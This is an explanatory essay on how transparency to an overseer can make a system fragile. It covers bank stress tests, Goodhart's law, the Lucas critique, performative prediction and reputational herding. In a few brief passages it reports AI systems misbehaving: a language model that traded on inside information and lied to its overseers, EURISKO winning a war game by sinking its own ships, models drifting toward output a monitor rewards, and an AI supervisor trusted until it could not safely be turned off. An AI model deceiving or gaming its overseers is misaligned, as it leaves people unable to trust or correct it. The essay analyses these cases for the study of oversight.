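# When Fuller Transparency to an Overseer Makes a System More Fragile

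## What does it mean for transparency to make a system more fragile?

An overseer, such as a bank supervisor, a manager or an AI developer, observes a set of agents (banks, employees or AI models) and can reward, restrict or correct them. Overseers usually want to see more, because they can stop a failure early if they see it coming. But agents react to oversight, and if many of them react in the same way, they end up holding similar positions or using similar methods. A mistake that would once have made one of them fail can then make most of them fail together. Economists have argued about this effect in banking for more than twenty years, and AI researchers have taken it up more recently.

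A system can become more dangerous even as every agent in it becomes safer. In *The paradox of perfect supervision*, a column on bank regulation, Danielsson calls it a fallacy of composition to think that prudent banks add up to a safe system. Danielsson argues that most banks use the standard models of Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, and so find the same risks in the same assets. When a large shock comes, the rules require each bank to cut its risk, so they all sell into a falling market. These sales deepen the fall, even though each is prudent on its own.

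Fragility is the chance that a large part of the system fails at once. It differs from individual risk, the chance that one agent fails, and an overseer can lower individual risk with a measure that also raises fragility.

### Three things called transparency

"Transparency" is ambiguous in this debate, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

Transparency to the overseer is how much the overseer can see of the agents' positions, actions, reasoning or internal state. For example, a bank sends its supervisor data on every loan, and an AI developer reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

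Transparency of the overseer is how much the agents know about the rule, model or test the overseer uses to judge them. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025), the US central bank, proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients behind its stress test, which calculates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. Under the proposal, banks would learn more about how the Fed judges them, but the Fed would not necessarily learn more about the banks. An AI model is in a similar position if it has information about what its grader rewards.

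Mutual transparency is how much the agents can see of each other, either directly or through what the overseer publishes. For example, banks can read each other's published test results, and AI agents that share a log can read each other's entries.

These two kinds of transparency can change independently. A supervisor can demand every loan file and keep its own model secret, or publish the model and ask for no new data. Yet arguments often start with one kind and end with the other. Danielsson's column, for example, complains that banks give supervisors more information than anyone can read in time, but the harm it attributes to this is shared blame after a crisis. It attributes the synchronisation of banks to the common models and metrics they all have to use. A supervisor could halve the data it collects without changing that synchronisation. The column therefore makes a decent case against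 uniform rules but a weak one against letting supervisors see more.

Experiments can blur the kinds too. In Baltaji and Varshney's *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), AI models played 4,320 games in groups of five. In each of fifteen rounds, players received ten points and chose how many to put into a shared pool that benefited everyone. One player, the leader, could fine the others, and in most versions players could also offer the leader points. Some groups saw a public record of past contributions, offers, acceptances and fines. The researchers then planted a free rider who contributed nothing and offered the leader one point a round. In groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the free rider reduced group earnings by 20% to 26% with the public record, depending on the leader's instructions, and by 15% to 19% without it.

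That harm from disclosure is real, but the disclosure mainly changed what members saw of one another. The leader could observe contributions in either version, so the overseer's view hardly changed. The record also listed the leader's fines, which made the overseer more transparent to the members by showing them how the leader behaved in practice. We can therefore learn little from this result about an overseer who sees more. The harm measured was also lost earnings, which is different from many agents failing at once.

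### Ten firms

An invented example shows how individual risk and fragility can diverge. Ten firms each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of one another. There are 252 ways to choose five firms out of ten, so the chance that exactly five fail is 252 × 0.05⁵ (for the five that fail) × 0.95⁵ (for the five that survive), or 0.0061%. Six or more failures add another 0.0003%. Five or more firms therefore fail together in about 0.006% of years, or once in roughly 16,000 years.

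Now the overseer gets a fuller view and the firms adapt to it. Each firm fails only about 3% of the time, but 2 of those 3 percentage points come from a single shock that makes all ten fail together. The remaining point comes from causes that affect each firm separately. The chance that five or more firms fail is therefore about 2%, since separate failures add only about 252 × 0.01⁵, or 0.0000025%. Joint failure previously had a 0.0064% chance, so it is now a little over 300 times more likely.

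| In a given year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one firm fails | 40% | 12% |
| Two or more fail | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Three or more fail | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Five or more fail | 0.006% | 2.0% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 2.0% |

An overseer who counts failures would see this as a clear improvement. The average falls from one firm failing every two years to three every ten years, and most years pass without any failure. There is a two-in-three chance that the common shock never occurs in twenty years of records.

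The whole of the damage comes from correlation. If the firms had reached 3% and stayed independent, the chance of five or more failing together would have dropped to about 0.0005%. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general form. For N agents whose errors each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

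(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the term divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In the ten-firm example, the correlation between any two firms' failures rises from 0 to about 0.66, and the variance of the share of firms that fail in a year roughly quadruples, even though each individual firm becomes steadier.

Someone who cares only about the average number of failures should accept the trade. Objecting to it requires a further premise, that ten failures at once do more harm than ten spread over many years. This is plausible for banks, since surviving banks can take over the customers of one failed bank but not if most banks have failed. It is less obvious elsewhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) considers employers who all rank applicants with one algorithm, which critics compare to a country planting a single crop. The paper argues that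 with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants go without work whether employers share one algorithm or use many, and concludes that the practice is less harmful than its critics suppose. This argument depends on the fixed number of jobs, and nothing similar fixes the number of banks that can fail. But the paper is right that the crop analogy doesn't settle the question by itself.

Safer agents do not usually make a system more dangerous, either. *Systemic risk and individual risk*, a study of listed banks in seventeen EU countries from 1999 to 2013, found that riskier banks contributed more to the risk of the whole system. The study did not track a system through a change in what its overseer could see, so the ten-firm case remains possible, but the finding suggests that it needs particular conditions.

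### What has to be true

Four conditions have to hold together before a fuller view makes the system more fragile:

1. What the overseer sees has consequences for the agents.
2. The agents can anticipate how the overseer will respond.
3. The cheapest way to satisfy the overseer is the same for many of them.
4. The overseer's measure misses a shock that hits this common choice.

A fuller view gives those being observed a reason to change their behavior only if what the overseer sees has consequences for them. A historian who collects bank data, for example, gives the banks no reason to lend differently. The consequence can be something other than a formal penalty, such as a higher capital requirement, a missed promotion or, for an AI model in training, the reward.

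If agents cannot anticipate the overseer, they have nothing definite to aim at, and their guesses will probably scatter. A published rule makes anticipation easy, but agents can manage without one. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, note that human regulators can stay deliberately vague, while an AI supervisor with fixed objectives would give markets visible trigger points around which to coordinate. Others could also work out its objectives by dealing with it repeatedly. Agents may not even need to reason about the overseer. If a developer rewards a model for output that a monitor likes, the model drifts toward such output whether or not it has any picture of the monitor. "Anticipate" therefore has to include plain learning from past results. (Adaptation of this kind is also the subject of the Lucas critique, the warning that relations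 estimated under one policy may not survive the next.)

When the easiest response differs from agent to agent, agents still adapt, and some may cheat, but they move in different directions. Whether their responses differ depends heavily on the design of the test. In the EU-wide stress test, banks use their own models to project their losses under a common scenario (European Central Bank, 2019), so the easiest way for a bank to look better depends partly on its own model. If one supervisor applies a single model to every bank, they can all look better by holding the same asset.

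The last condition matters most, because if the measure misses nothing important, everyone crowds into a position that really is safe and their similarity does little harm. Ross and colleagues show its importance in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value they controlled. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price tracked the true value more closely. In a further run, the researchers gave every model the same stream of commentary, which falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error then rose with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline when models made up the whole market. Only 42% to 68% of the models' orders pushed the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with all of them under neutral commentary. The simulation had no overseer, and the errors were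 bound to coincide because every model read the same falsehood. Still, the same models had steadied the market when the information they shared was sound.

More transparency to the overseer affects these conditions in opposite ways. An overseer who sees more can attach consequences to more of what agents do, which leaves them less room to differ, but is also less likely to miss the shock. In the ten-firm example, an overseer who saw enough to detect the common exposure could act on those 2 points directly. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

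### Gaming and convergence

Gaming means improving the measured result without improving what the measure stands for. A bank games a test if it sells risky assets shortly before the test date and buys them back afterwards. Convergence means that agents come to hold similar positions, use similar methods or give similar accounts of themselves. Either can occur without the other, though people often treat them as one problem.

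Firms can game a test and still become less alike. *Gaming the test?* (Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, 2025) compared banks in the EU-wide stress tests of 2021 and 2023 with similar banks outside them. The tested banks inflated their capital ratios before the tests began. Slides on the study (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) put the rise at about 2 percentage points for the banks that went on to score worst. Yet the tested banks' portfolios became less similar, by about 1% before the test and 2% during and after it. These changes are small, and according to the slides, the test matters less for capital requirements in Europe than in the United States. So it is hard to know whether European banks stayed different because their cheapest responses differed or because less was at stake.

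*The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025) found that the largest US banks, by contrast, responded to stress tests by shifting their lending toward similarly diversified portfolios, and that their contributions to systemic risk rose. *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* found that banks with poor results moved toward the portfolios of banks that had done well. This can happen without any bank cheating. Each bank did spread its loans more widely, but because they all spread them in a similar way, the combined portfolio became more concentrated.

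Banks may also become more alike because the overseer misjudges them. *Stress tests and model monoculture* (Rhee and Dogra, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which regulators publish stress test results that label some healthy banks as risky. Banks respond by choosing portfolios that regulators deem safe, which makes the system less diverse.

Agents can converge without an overseer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)* warns that AI agents built on similar models and overlapping data may settle on similar strategies without collaborating. Its further claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional is wrong, because banks that all sell in a panic have not agreed to do so. Daníelsson and colleagues offer a better account, in which more powerful risk measurement moves each institution closer to its own best portfolio and, in doing so, closer to everyone else's.

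The difference matters for what an overseer should look for. An audit can catch a bank that moves its risky assets elsewhere for a week, but it will find nothing wrong with ten banks that honestly hold the same loans. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) distinguishes the two dangers in a dissent from the Fed's plan to publish its models. Barr predicts that banks will game the models by moving into assets whose risks the models underestimate. Separately, Barr warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk management and rely on the supervisor's models. Barr also predicts that banks may crowd into the assets the models treat favourably, which would combine the two dangers, since banks that can all read the same model can all find the same loophole.

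## Why do regularities break once an overseer acts on them?

An overseer usually learns about agents from their past behaviour. A central bank studies how much money people hold at different interest rates, and a bank supervisor studies which loans went bad. When the overseer acts on a pattern in that behaviour, the agents' circumstances change, and they may stop behaving in the way that produced the pattern. The economists Charles Goodhart and Robert Lucas gave this problem its modern form in the mid-1970s. Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, came to it through an equation that failed, and Lucas came to it through theory.

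### The Bank of England's equation

In the late 1960s, economists disagreed about whether the demand for money was predictable. If it was, a central bank could control the amount of money in the economy through interest rates alone. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls testing whether demand was predictable, using British data, for the Bank of England. He found a fairly stable relationship for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits.

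The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its restrictions on lending by the main banks, which had been in place more or less continuously since 1939. If interest rates could serve the same purpose, the restrictions were unnecessary. After the Bank lifted them in 1971, the banks began to compete for large deposits by offering better rates, and broad money grew much faster than Goodhart's equation predicted. Goodhart thinks the competition may even have made it profitable for some borrowers to take out a bank loan and deposit the money straight back with a bank, which raises the measured stock of money without anyone buying anything.

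Hacche measured the failure in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974) by fitting equations to data from 1963 to 1971 and using them to predict the ten quarters after the reform. Broad money grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten. In eight of those quarters the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about once in twenty quarters if the equation still holds. For companies' holdings of broad money, the error in one quarter of 1973 exceeded 11%. The equation for narrow money had only two errors of more than twice its standard error. Hacche blamed the reform for changing how banks behaved, and found that companies' holdings became easier to explain once the equation included the interest rate on certificates of deposit, the tradable receipts that banks had started to issue for large deposits.

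Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he made this point in what *Whither Now?* calls a "jocular footnote", which said that any regularity economists find in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted reference entry in Goodhart's own words, describes it as a throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

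The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997. It is catchier than Goodhart's remark but less exact. Goodhart was describing a relation between two quantities, which can fail while the measure itself stays accurate. In 1973 the Bank could still count the money well, but it could no longer infer much from the count.

The British episode is weaker evidence for the law than its fame suggests. The reform freed banks to bid for interest-bearing deposits, which are counted in broad money (M3). This could explain why the M3 equation failed and the M1 equation survived, whether or not the Bank had been paying special attention to M3. Critics at the time argued instead that monetary policy was too loose. The pattern across countries is better evidence, although Goodhart does not say how many countries fit it.

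The reference entry also describes how authorities that have set a target may go easy on firms they catch manipulating the figures, because the authorities want to show that the target has been met. An overseer with a full view can therefore still end up with bad data.

### Lucas's argument

Goodhart had an observation, and Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), had a reason to expect it. Lucas was attacking the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. In simplified form, these models had the structure

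yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices and so on), x is policy, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To compare two policies, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions that people make based on the policy they expect. If the policy changes, the best decision changes, and so does θ. Economists would therefore have to estimate θ as a function of the policy rule, which they can't do with data from a single rule.

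Suppose unemployment follows the rule

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Inflation has stayed close to 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. Unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and it falls by half a point for each point that inflation exceeds them. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment will find that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, which fits every year on record. The government wants unemployment of 4%, so it chooses inflation of 4%. This works in the first year, when people still expect 2%, because 5 − 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 4. But once 4% is the policy, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5 − 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 5, with inflation twice as high as before. Because expectations have changed, the economist's equation has become unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

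To keep unemployment at 4%, the government would have to keep inflation two points above what people expect every year. If people always expect last year's rate, that means inflation of 6%, then 8%, then 10%. Eventually, people would learn to expect the acceleration too.

Lucas also showed that the 0.5 itself can change with policy. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises more than expected, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up. They attribute a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the surprise to demand for their own product and produce more in response, where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If the two variances are equal, sellers respond to half of the surprise. If a government makes policy erratic in order to surprise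 sellers, and this triples σ², they respond to only a quarter, so the same surprise has half the effect.

The errors can be large. American economists estimating how much a tax credit would raise investment in equipment assumed that firms would treat the credit as permanent. But firms that expect the credit to end have a reason to buy sooner. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and then stays off for five would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit of the same size. He expected more realistic assumptions about delays to lower this figure somewhat, but still thought the true effect might be several times the published estimates.

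Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, but a good record under one policy is no evidence that a model will forecast well under another. The economist in the inflation example had a perfect record until the government used the equation.

Lucas's conclusion about openness complicates the case for hiding rules from the agents they govern. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the change slowly and in ways nobody can forecast. If it announces and explains a new rule, economists have some hope of predicting the response. Policymakers who want to forecast what citizens will do therefore "must take the latter into their confidence". Bank supervisors face the same choice, because hiding a rule makes it harder for banks to game but also makes the banks' behavior harder to predict.

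### How much it matters in practice

Taken strictly, the critique would rule out a lot of everyday policy advice. In *Monetary Policy Models*, Christopher Sims recalls that many economists concluded they had nothing useful to contribute to a central bank's monthly decisions and should only compare permanent rules. Sims thought this went too far, because most decisions carry out a rule that people already know, or one that changes slowly, so the past remains a fair guide to how people will react. In *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?*, he argues that they are. Anyone who uses a model to choose a policy has to make uncertain assumptions about what causes what. Sims prefers vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all the variables, because they let an economist measure that uncertainty.

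Leeper and Zha (2003) made this more precise by defining a "modest" intervention as one too small or too ordinary to change people's beliefs about which policy regime they live under. They found that many of the moves the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, so a model fitted to past data can predict their effects. In the inflation example, if the rate normally varies between 1% and 3%, a year at 2.5% would not change anyone's beliefs and the old equation would predict correctly, but several years at 4% would change them.

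Economists also disagree about whether the critique shows up in real data. Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed the literature citing Lucas and found that few of the many authors who invoked the critique had tested it, and that there was very little evidence the problem had mattered in practice. Lindé (2001) replied that the usual test is poor at detecting the problem. In a simulated economy where the critique was true by construction, the test often missed it in samples of realistic length. Rudebusch (2005) concluded that standard American models had looked stable despite changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour because those changes were too small to shift the equations noticeably, even in an economy where people look ahead.

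These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Equations often survive actual policy changes because most of those changes are small. A supervisor who asks a bank for one more set of loan files therefore has some reason to expect the equations to hold. They are much less likely to hold if the supervisor introduces a new test that decides whether a bank may pay a dividend, since every bank will notice it.

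### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when companies began to use predictions to make decisions about people. If a lender charges more to applicants whom its model rates as risky, the higher payments may cause some of them to default. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction. In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters θ tries to minimise its error on data from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model, so they write it as D(θ). The average error of a model once it is in use, which they call its performative risk, is then

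PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the error on a single case Z.

The obvious remedy is to collect new data and retrain. Suppose a supervisor tells a bank what percentage of its loans will go bad, and the bank lends more carefully when the prediction is worse, so that

actual bad loans = 10 − 0.5 × prediction.

Before the supervisor made any predictions, 10% of loans went bad, so it first predicts 10%. The bank becomes more cautious, and only 5% go bad. The supervisor retrains its model and predicts 5%, the bank becomes less cautious, and 7.5% go bad. The next result is 6.25%, and the predictions eventually settle at about 6.7%, which is correct given the behaviour it causes. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. Retraining a model at a stable point on the data that result from its predictions leaves it unchanged.

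Retraining doesn't always reach a correct prediction. If the bank reacts three times as strongly, so that actual bad loans = 10 − 1.5 × prediction, a prediction of 4 would be correct. But a supervisor who starts at 5 gets 2.5, then 6.25, then 0.6, then 9.1, moving further from 4 with each round. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data move when the model changes, γ is how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β is how sensitive the slope of the error is to the data. In this example, which uses squared error, retraining converges only if actual bad loans change by less than 1 when the prediction changes by 1.

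Unlike Lucas's critique, "Performative Prediction" doesn't require agents who form expectations. Its map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The map can describe how a bank responds after reading the supervisor's rule, or how an AI model changes when its developer trains it on its written reasoning.

At a stable point the predictions fit, but the outcome need not be good, and the performative risk need not be the lowest possible. A model can lower its performative risk by predicting better or by making the population easier to predict. If a supervisor makes the same prediction for every bank, the average squared error can't fall below the variance of the banks' results. If the model pushes all the banks into similar loans, that variance falls in ordinary years and the model looks more accurate. An authority that judged its model by accuracy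 alone would take this as progress.

### An AI supervisor with everyone's data

Suppose a financial authority gave an AI access to every firm's records and asked it to keep the financial system safe. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that its success would depend on which of two jobs it was doing. The micro job covers fraud, compliance and the day-to-day risks of individual firms. They expect AI to do this well because cases are plentiful, a rulebook sets out most of the objectives, and mistakes show up quickly. The macro job is to prevent crises that may be decades away, and they think full access to the data would not be enough for that.

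One reason comes directly from Lucas. The AI can learn from records how banks reacted to past policies, but not how they would react to a policy nobody has tried, because that reaction depends on what the banks would come to believe about the policy. Those beliefs are not in the data, however many transactions the authority collects.

Crises are also rare. A typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If crises struck at random at that rate, a country would have about an even chance of going thirty years without one. An AI supervisor could therefore build an excellent record before facing its first crisis. Daníelsson and colleagues worry that authorities would come to trust it during those years and give it more responsibility, until they could no longer safely turn it off.

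Pooling data from many countries gives more cases, but each crisis differs in important ways. Daníelsson and colleagues point out that the market for subprime mortgages, the risky American home loans behind the 2008 crisis, was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half the money, the loss would have been under $300 billion. The American stock market lost about $600 billion on one day in October 1987, with almost no effect on the wider economy. An AI that had learned to look for large losses would have wrongly ranked the 1987 crash as the more serious event. The damage in 2008 came from hidden links between institutions, which nobody knew to look for until they began to fail.

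A fuller view also produces more false alarms. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect a system that watched for every threat to issue a very large number of warnings, most of them wrong. Even a detector that flags 90% of crisis years and only 10% of calm ones would give about one correct warning and four false ones over 43 years with one crisis. If the authority acts on the correct warning and prevents the crisis, the data the AI learns from will show that warning as a fifth false alarm.

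Some firms also want to get round the supervisor, and fixed objectives would make an AI easier for them to predict than a human. Daníelsson and colleagues add that a firm needs to find only one loophole, while the AI has to watch the whole system and predict how everyone will react whenever it closes a loophole. The standard defence is to respond somewhat randomly, as human supervisors do without trying. But an authority that deliberately treated two identical banks differently would have trouble justifying that in court.

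Fixed objectives can also mislead the AI that pursues them. Daníelsson and colleagues describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so the rest of the fleet could keep moving. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories and eventually told its creator to stay away.

Part of this argument is out of date. Daníelsson and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone could give an AI an objective as abstract as "keep the system safe", and they doubted that AI could reason with economic theory. Current models accept vague instructions in ordinary language and can reason about theory well enough to analyse a policy that has no precedent. So an AI supervisor need not have a numerical target that firms can reverse-engineer, but it may still be easy to predict. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*,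 Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) write that central banks will probably have to rely on commercial AI vendors. A bank that can rent the same model as its supervisor can ask the model whether a planned trade looks suspicious, as many times as it likes.

### Asking the firms' AI directly

Danielsson and Uthemann's 2025 paper also proposes a way to learn how firms would react to something new. Banks increasingly let AI make decisions, so the authority's AI could query theirs about what they would do if, for example, a certain market fell by 20% or the authority changed a capital rule. It could then feed the combined answers back as a new scenario and repeat the query, to see whether the reactions die down or build into a wave of selling. The firms would not have to hand over their data. The authority could look for the level of stress at which many systems would start to sell together, and test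 interventions before it needed them.

Lucas objected that past data show what people decided under old policies but not how they would decide under new ones. A supervisor who can question the decision-maker about a policy that doesn't exist yet is no longer limited to past data, which answers part of his objection. In 1976, nobody could question a human treasurer this way thousands of times in an afternoon.

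The objection applies again, however, once the authority acts on the answers. If a bank's system answers that it would sell everything at the first sign of trouble, the authority may require the bank to hold more capital. The bank then has a reason to connect a system that gives reassuring answers. The same paper warns that private systems optimise against reporting requirements while complying with them, and it cites an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. An authority could reduce the problem by questioning a sealed copy of the system the bank runs. It would still have to check that the copy behaves like the live system, and it could rarely check this for behaviour in a crisis.

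Even with honest answers, an overseer may not be able to tell what would happen. Whether a bank should sell in a panic depends on what it expects the others to do. Holding is best if they all hold, but if they all sell, the last to sell may go bankrupt. The same banks with the same AI could reach either outcome after the same shock, so a simulation may produce one and the real event the other. Human decisions add to the uncertainty. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that nobody can predict how future politicians, bank chiefs and central bank governors will act.

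The questions also give the banks information. A bank whose system receives forty queries about commercial property in one morning learns what worries the central bank. If every bank receives the same queries, the central bank has given them all a common signal to act on, and may also have given them the idea of selling.

Danielsson and Uthemann combine the links with emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators cross a preset threshold, because they expect AI to compress a crisis from days into minutes or hours. In earlier work with Macrae, they warned that visible trigger points help firms coordinate. The proposal doesn't directly contradict that warning, because coordination can also be useful. If every bank knows that the central bank will lend, each has less reason to run. But banks that count on the loans may also take more risk. The proposal would limit this by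 requiring collateral and lending less than the collateral is worth. Whether those terms are strict enough again depends on how banks will behave under a policy that nobody has tried.

The links therefore look most useful for the micro job. If a bank's AI explains how it would apply a lending rule, the supervisor can compare the explanation with thousands of real loans the following month. The authority would also learn more about crises than it knows now, but a crisis is when it would have to rely most on the AI's answers, and those are the answers it would have been least able to check.

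### Adaptation does not have to mean convergence

Lucas's argument implies that each agent's best decision changes with the policy, but not that agents become alike, because different agents can have different best decisions. In the inflation example, everyone comes to expect 4%, but lenders respond by asking for higher interest and borrowers by agreeing to pay it. Suppose instead that a supervisor makes loans on commercial property more expensive for banks. A bank with many household customers may move into mortgages, and one that knows local exporters may lend to them. The supervisor's old model of loan losses would fail for both banks, even though they would have less in common than before.

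Convergence also requires that the same response be easiest for many agents. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) give two reasons why this might hold in finance, neither of which depends on an overseer. First, one firm's move often makes the same move more attractive to others, as in a run. Second, firms may come to see the world in the same way, particularly if they buy their AI from a handful of vendors. When their views differ, some sell and others buy after a shock, and the market absorbs it.

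An overseer that judges every bank with a single model can make the banks more alike, but we can't tell whether it has done so just because a regularity broke down. The European banks that inflated their capital ratios before their stress tests adapted much as Lucas would have predicted, yet they became slightly less alike.

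## When does being watched make people act alike?

Agents can find the same response easiest without sharing a rule, because most of them want to look capable. Someone who cares about reputation has a reason to do what observers expect of a capable person, even when private information favors a different action. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models this problem and distinguishes observing an agent's actions from observing their consequences. In the model, only observing the actions can do harm.

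This was surprising because Bengt Holmström had shown in 1979 that more information about an agent never hurts when the employer's problem is to get the agent to work hard. Prat looked at a different problem, in which the agent has knowledge the employer needs but cares only about seeming able, and the employer can't write a contract that rewards good use of that knowledge.

### An analyst who wants to look able

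Suppose an employer hires an analyst to predict which firms will fail. Half of all firms fail, and half of all analysts are able, but nobody knows which, not even the analysts. For each firm, the analyst gets a private signal of failure or survival. An able analyst always gets the right signal about a firm that is going to fail, but only a coin flip about a firm that will survive. A poor analyst gets a coin flip every time. (The setting is invented, but the probabilities come from Prat's own example.)

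The signals are worth following because a signal of failure is correct 60% of the time and a signal of survival 67% of the time. An analyst who follows them judges 62.5% of firms correctly.

If the employer sees only whether each prediction was right, the employer's belief that the analyst is able rises from 50% to 60% after a right prediction and falls to 40% after a wrong one. The analyst therefore wants to be right as often as possible, and so follows the signal.

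Now let the employer see the prediction as well. If analysts went on following their signals, the employer would believe that an analyst is able with these probabilities:

| | Firm fails | Firm survives |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst predicted failure | 67% | 50% |
| Analyst predicted survival | 0% | 50% |

Suppose an analyst's signal points to survival. If the firm survives, either prediction leaves the analyst with the same reputation. If it fails, having predicted survival ruins that reputation, because an able analyst never misses a failing firm. On average, the honest prediction leaves the analyst's reputation at 33% and the dishonest one at 56%, so the analyst predicts failure. The employer can work this out too, and stops drawing conclusions from the predictions. Prat proves that in this case no equilibrium exists in which predictions carry any information. The predictions are right half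 the time, down from 62.5%, and the employer can no longer tell able analysts from poor ones. A bank would be in a similar position if it picked the portfolio its supervisor thinks safe over one it has private reasons to think safer.

The result depends on able analysts being much better at recognising one outcome than the other. When both outcomes are equally likely and failure is the flattering prediction, honesty survives a full view only if

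A₀/A₁ ≥ F₀/F₁.

A₀ is how much more often able analysts get the right signal than poor ones when the firm survives, and A₁ is the same advantage when it fails. F₀ and F₁ are how often analysts as a whole get a signal of failure for surviving and failing firms. In the example, A₀/A₁ is 0 and F₀/F₁ is two-thirds, so the analyst won't report honestly. If able analysts also recognised surviving firms 75% of the time, both ratios would equal one-half, and the analyst would be only just willing to report honestly. Above 75%, the employer should look, because the analyst will make the same predictions either way and the employer will learn more about who is able.

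Seeing consequences has a different effect because an analyst who bluffs loses reputation when the prediction proves wrong. Suppose able analysts recognise surviving firms 80% of the time. An employer who sees both predictions and results will get honest predictions, since an analyst with a signal of survival expects a reputation of 44% from honesty and 39% from bluffing. If the employer sees the predictions but never learns the results, predicting failure leaves a reputation of 55% and predicting survival 44%, so the analyst bluffs by predicting failure. In Prat's words, "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." Prat infers that an overseer should not reveal decisions before their results, and notes that even Sweden, despite its openness, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have implemented it.

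An overseer may find it hard to keep a promise not to look. Once the analyst has made an honest prediction, the employer always gains by reading it, and gains most when the analyst was honest only because of the promise. An analyst who expects the employer to break the promise will bluff from the start.

Prat offers one piece of real-world evidence, a 1992 study suggesting that American pension funds earned less than mutual funds. Pension fund clients talk to managers about their strategies, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. The lower returns fit the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

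### Sharing the blame

Prat's analyst works alone, but the managers in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) watch one another. Because they worry about their reputations, they copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to see the same evidence, while poor ones see unrelated noise. Moreno de Barreda explains in *Reputational Herding* (2011) that observers therefore think better of a manager who made the same choice as others, whether or not the investment paid off.

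Suppose half of managers are able, able managers all see the same signal, and the rest flip coins. If two managers follow their own signals, then before anyone knows who was right, each is able with probability 60% if they agree and 33% if they disagree. So a manager who moves second and has doubts does better to keep quiet and copy the first. If the investment fails, they share the blame, since the same misleading signal could have fooled two able managers.

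Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, show that its model produces herding even without correlated signals, except in degenerate cases, though correlated signals make the herding easier to explain. People do need to see each other's choices to copy them, and an overseer can make this possible by publishing what it collects. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) warns that requiring funds to disclose their portfolios more often could make it easier for managers with poor reputations to copy good managers.

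Concern for reputation can also make people act less alike. In both Prat's model and Scharfstein and Stein's, agents don't know how able they are. In other models they do know, and some take unusual positions to look confident. So we can't tell from theory alone whether a given group will conform when watched.

### The transcripts in the Federal Reserve's archive

The best evidence comes from an unplanned change at the Federal Reserve. Since the 1970s, staff had taped meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that no recordings or transcripts were kept afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the Fed had kept nearly verbatim transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and from then on members assumed that the public would eventually read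 whatever they said. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

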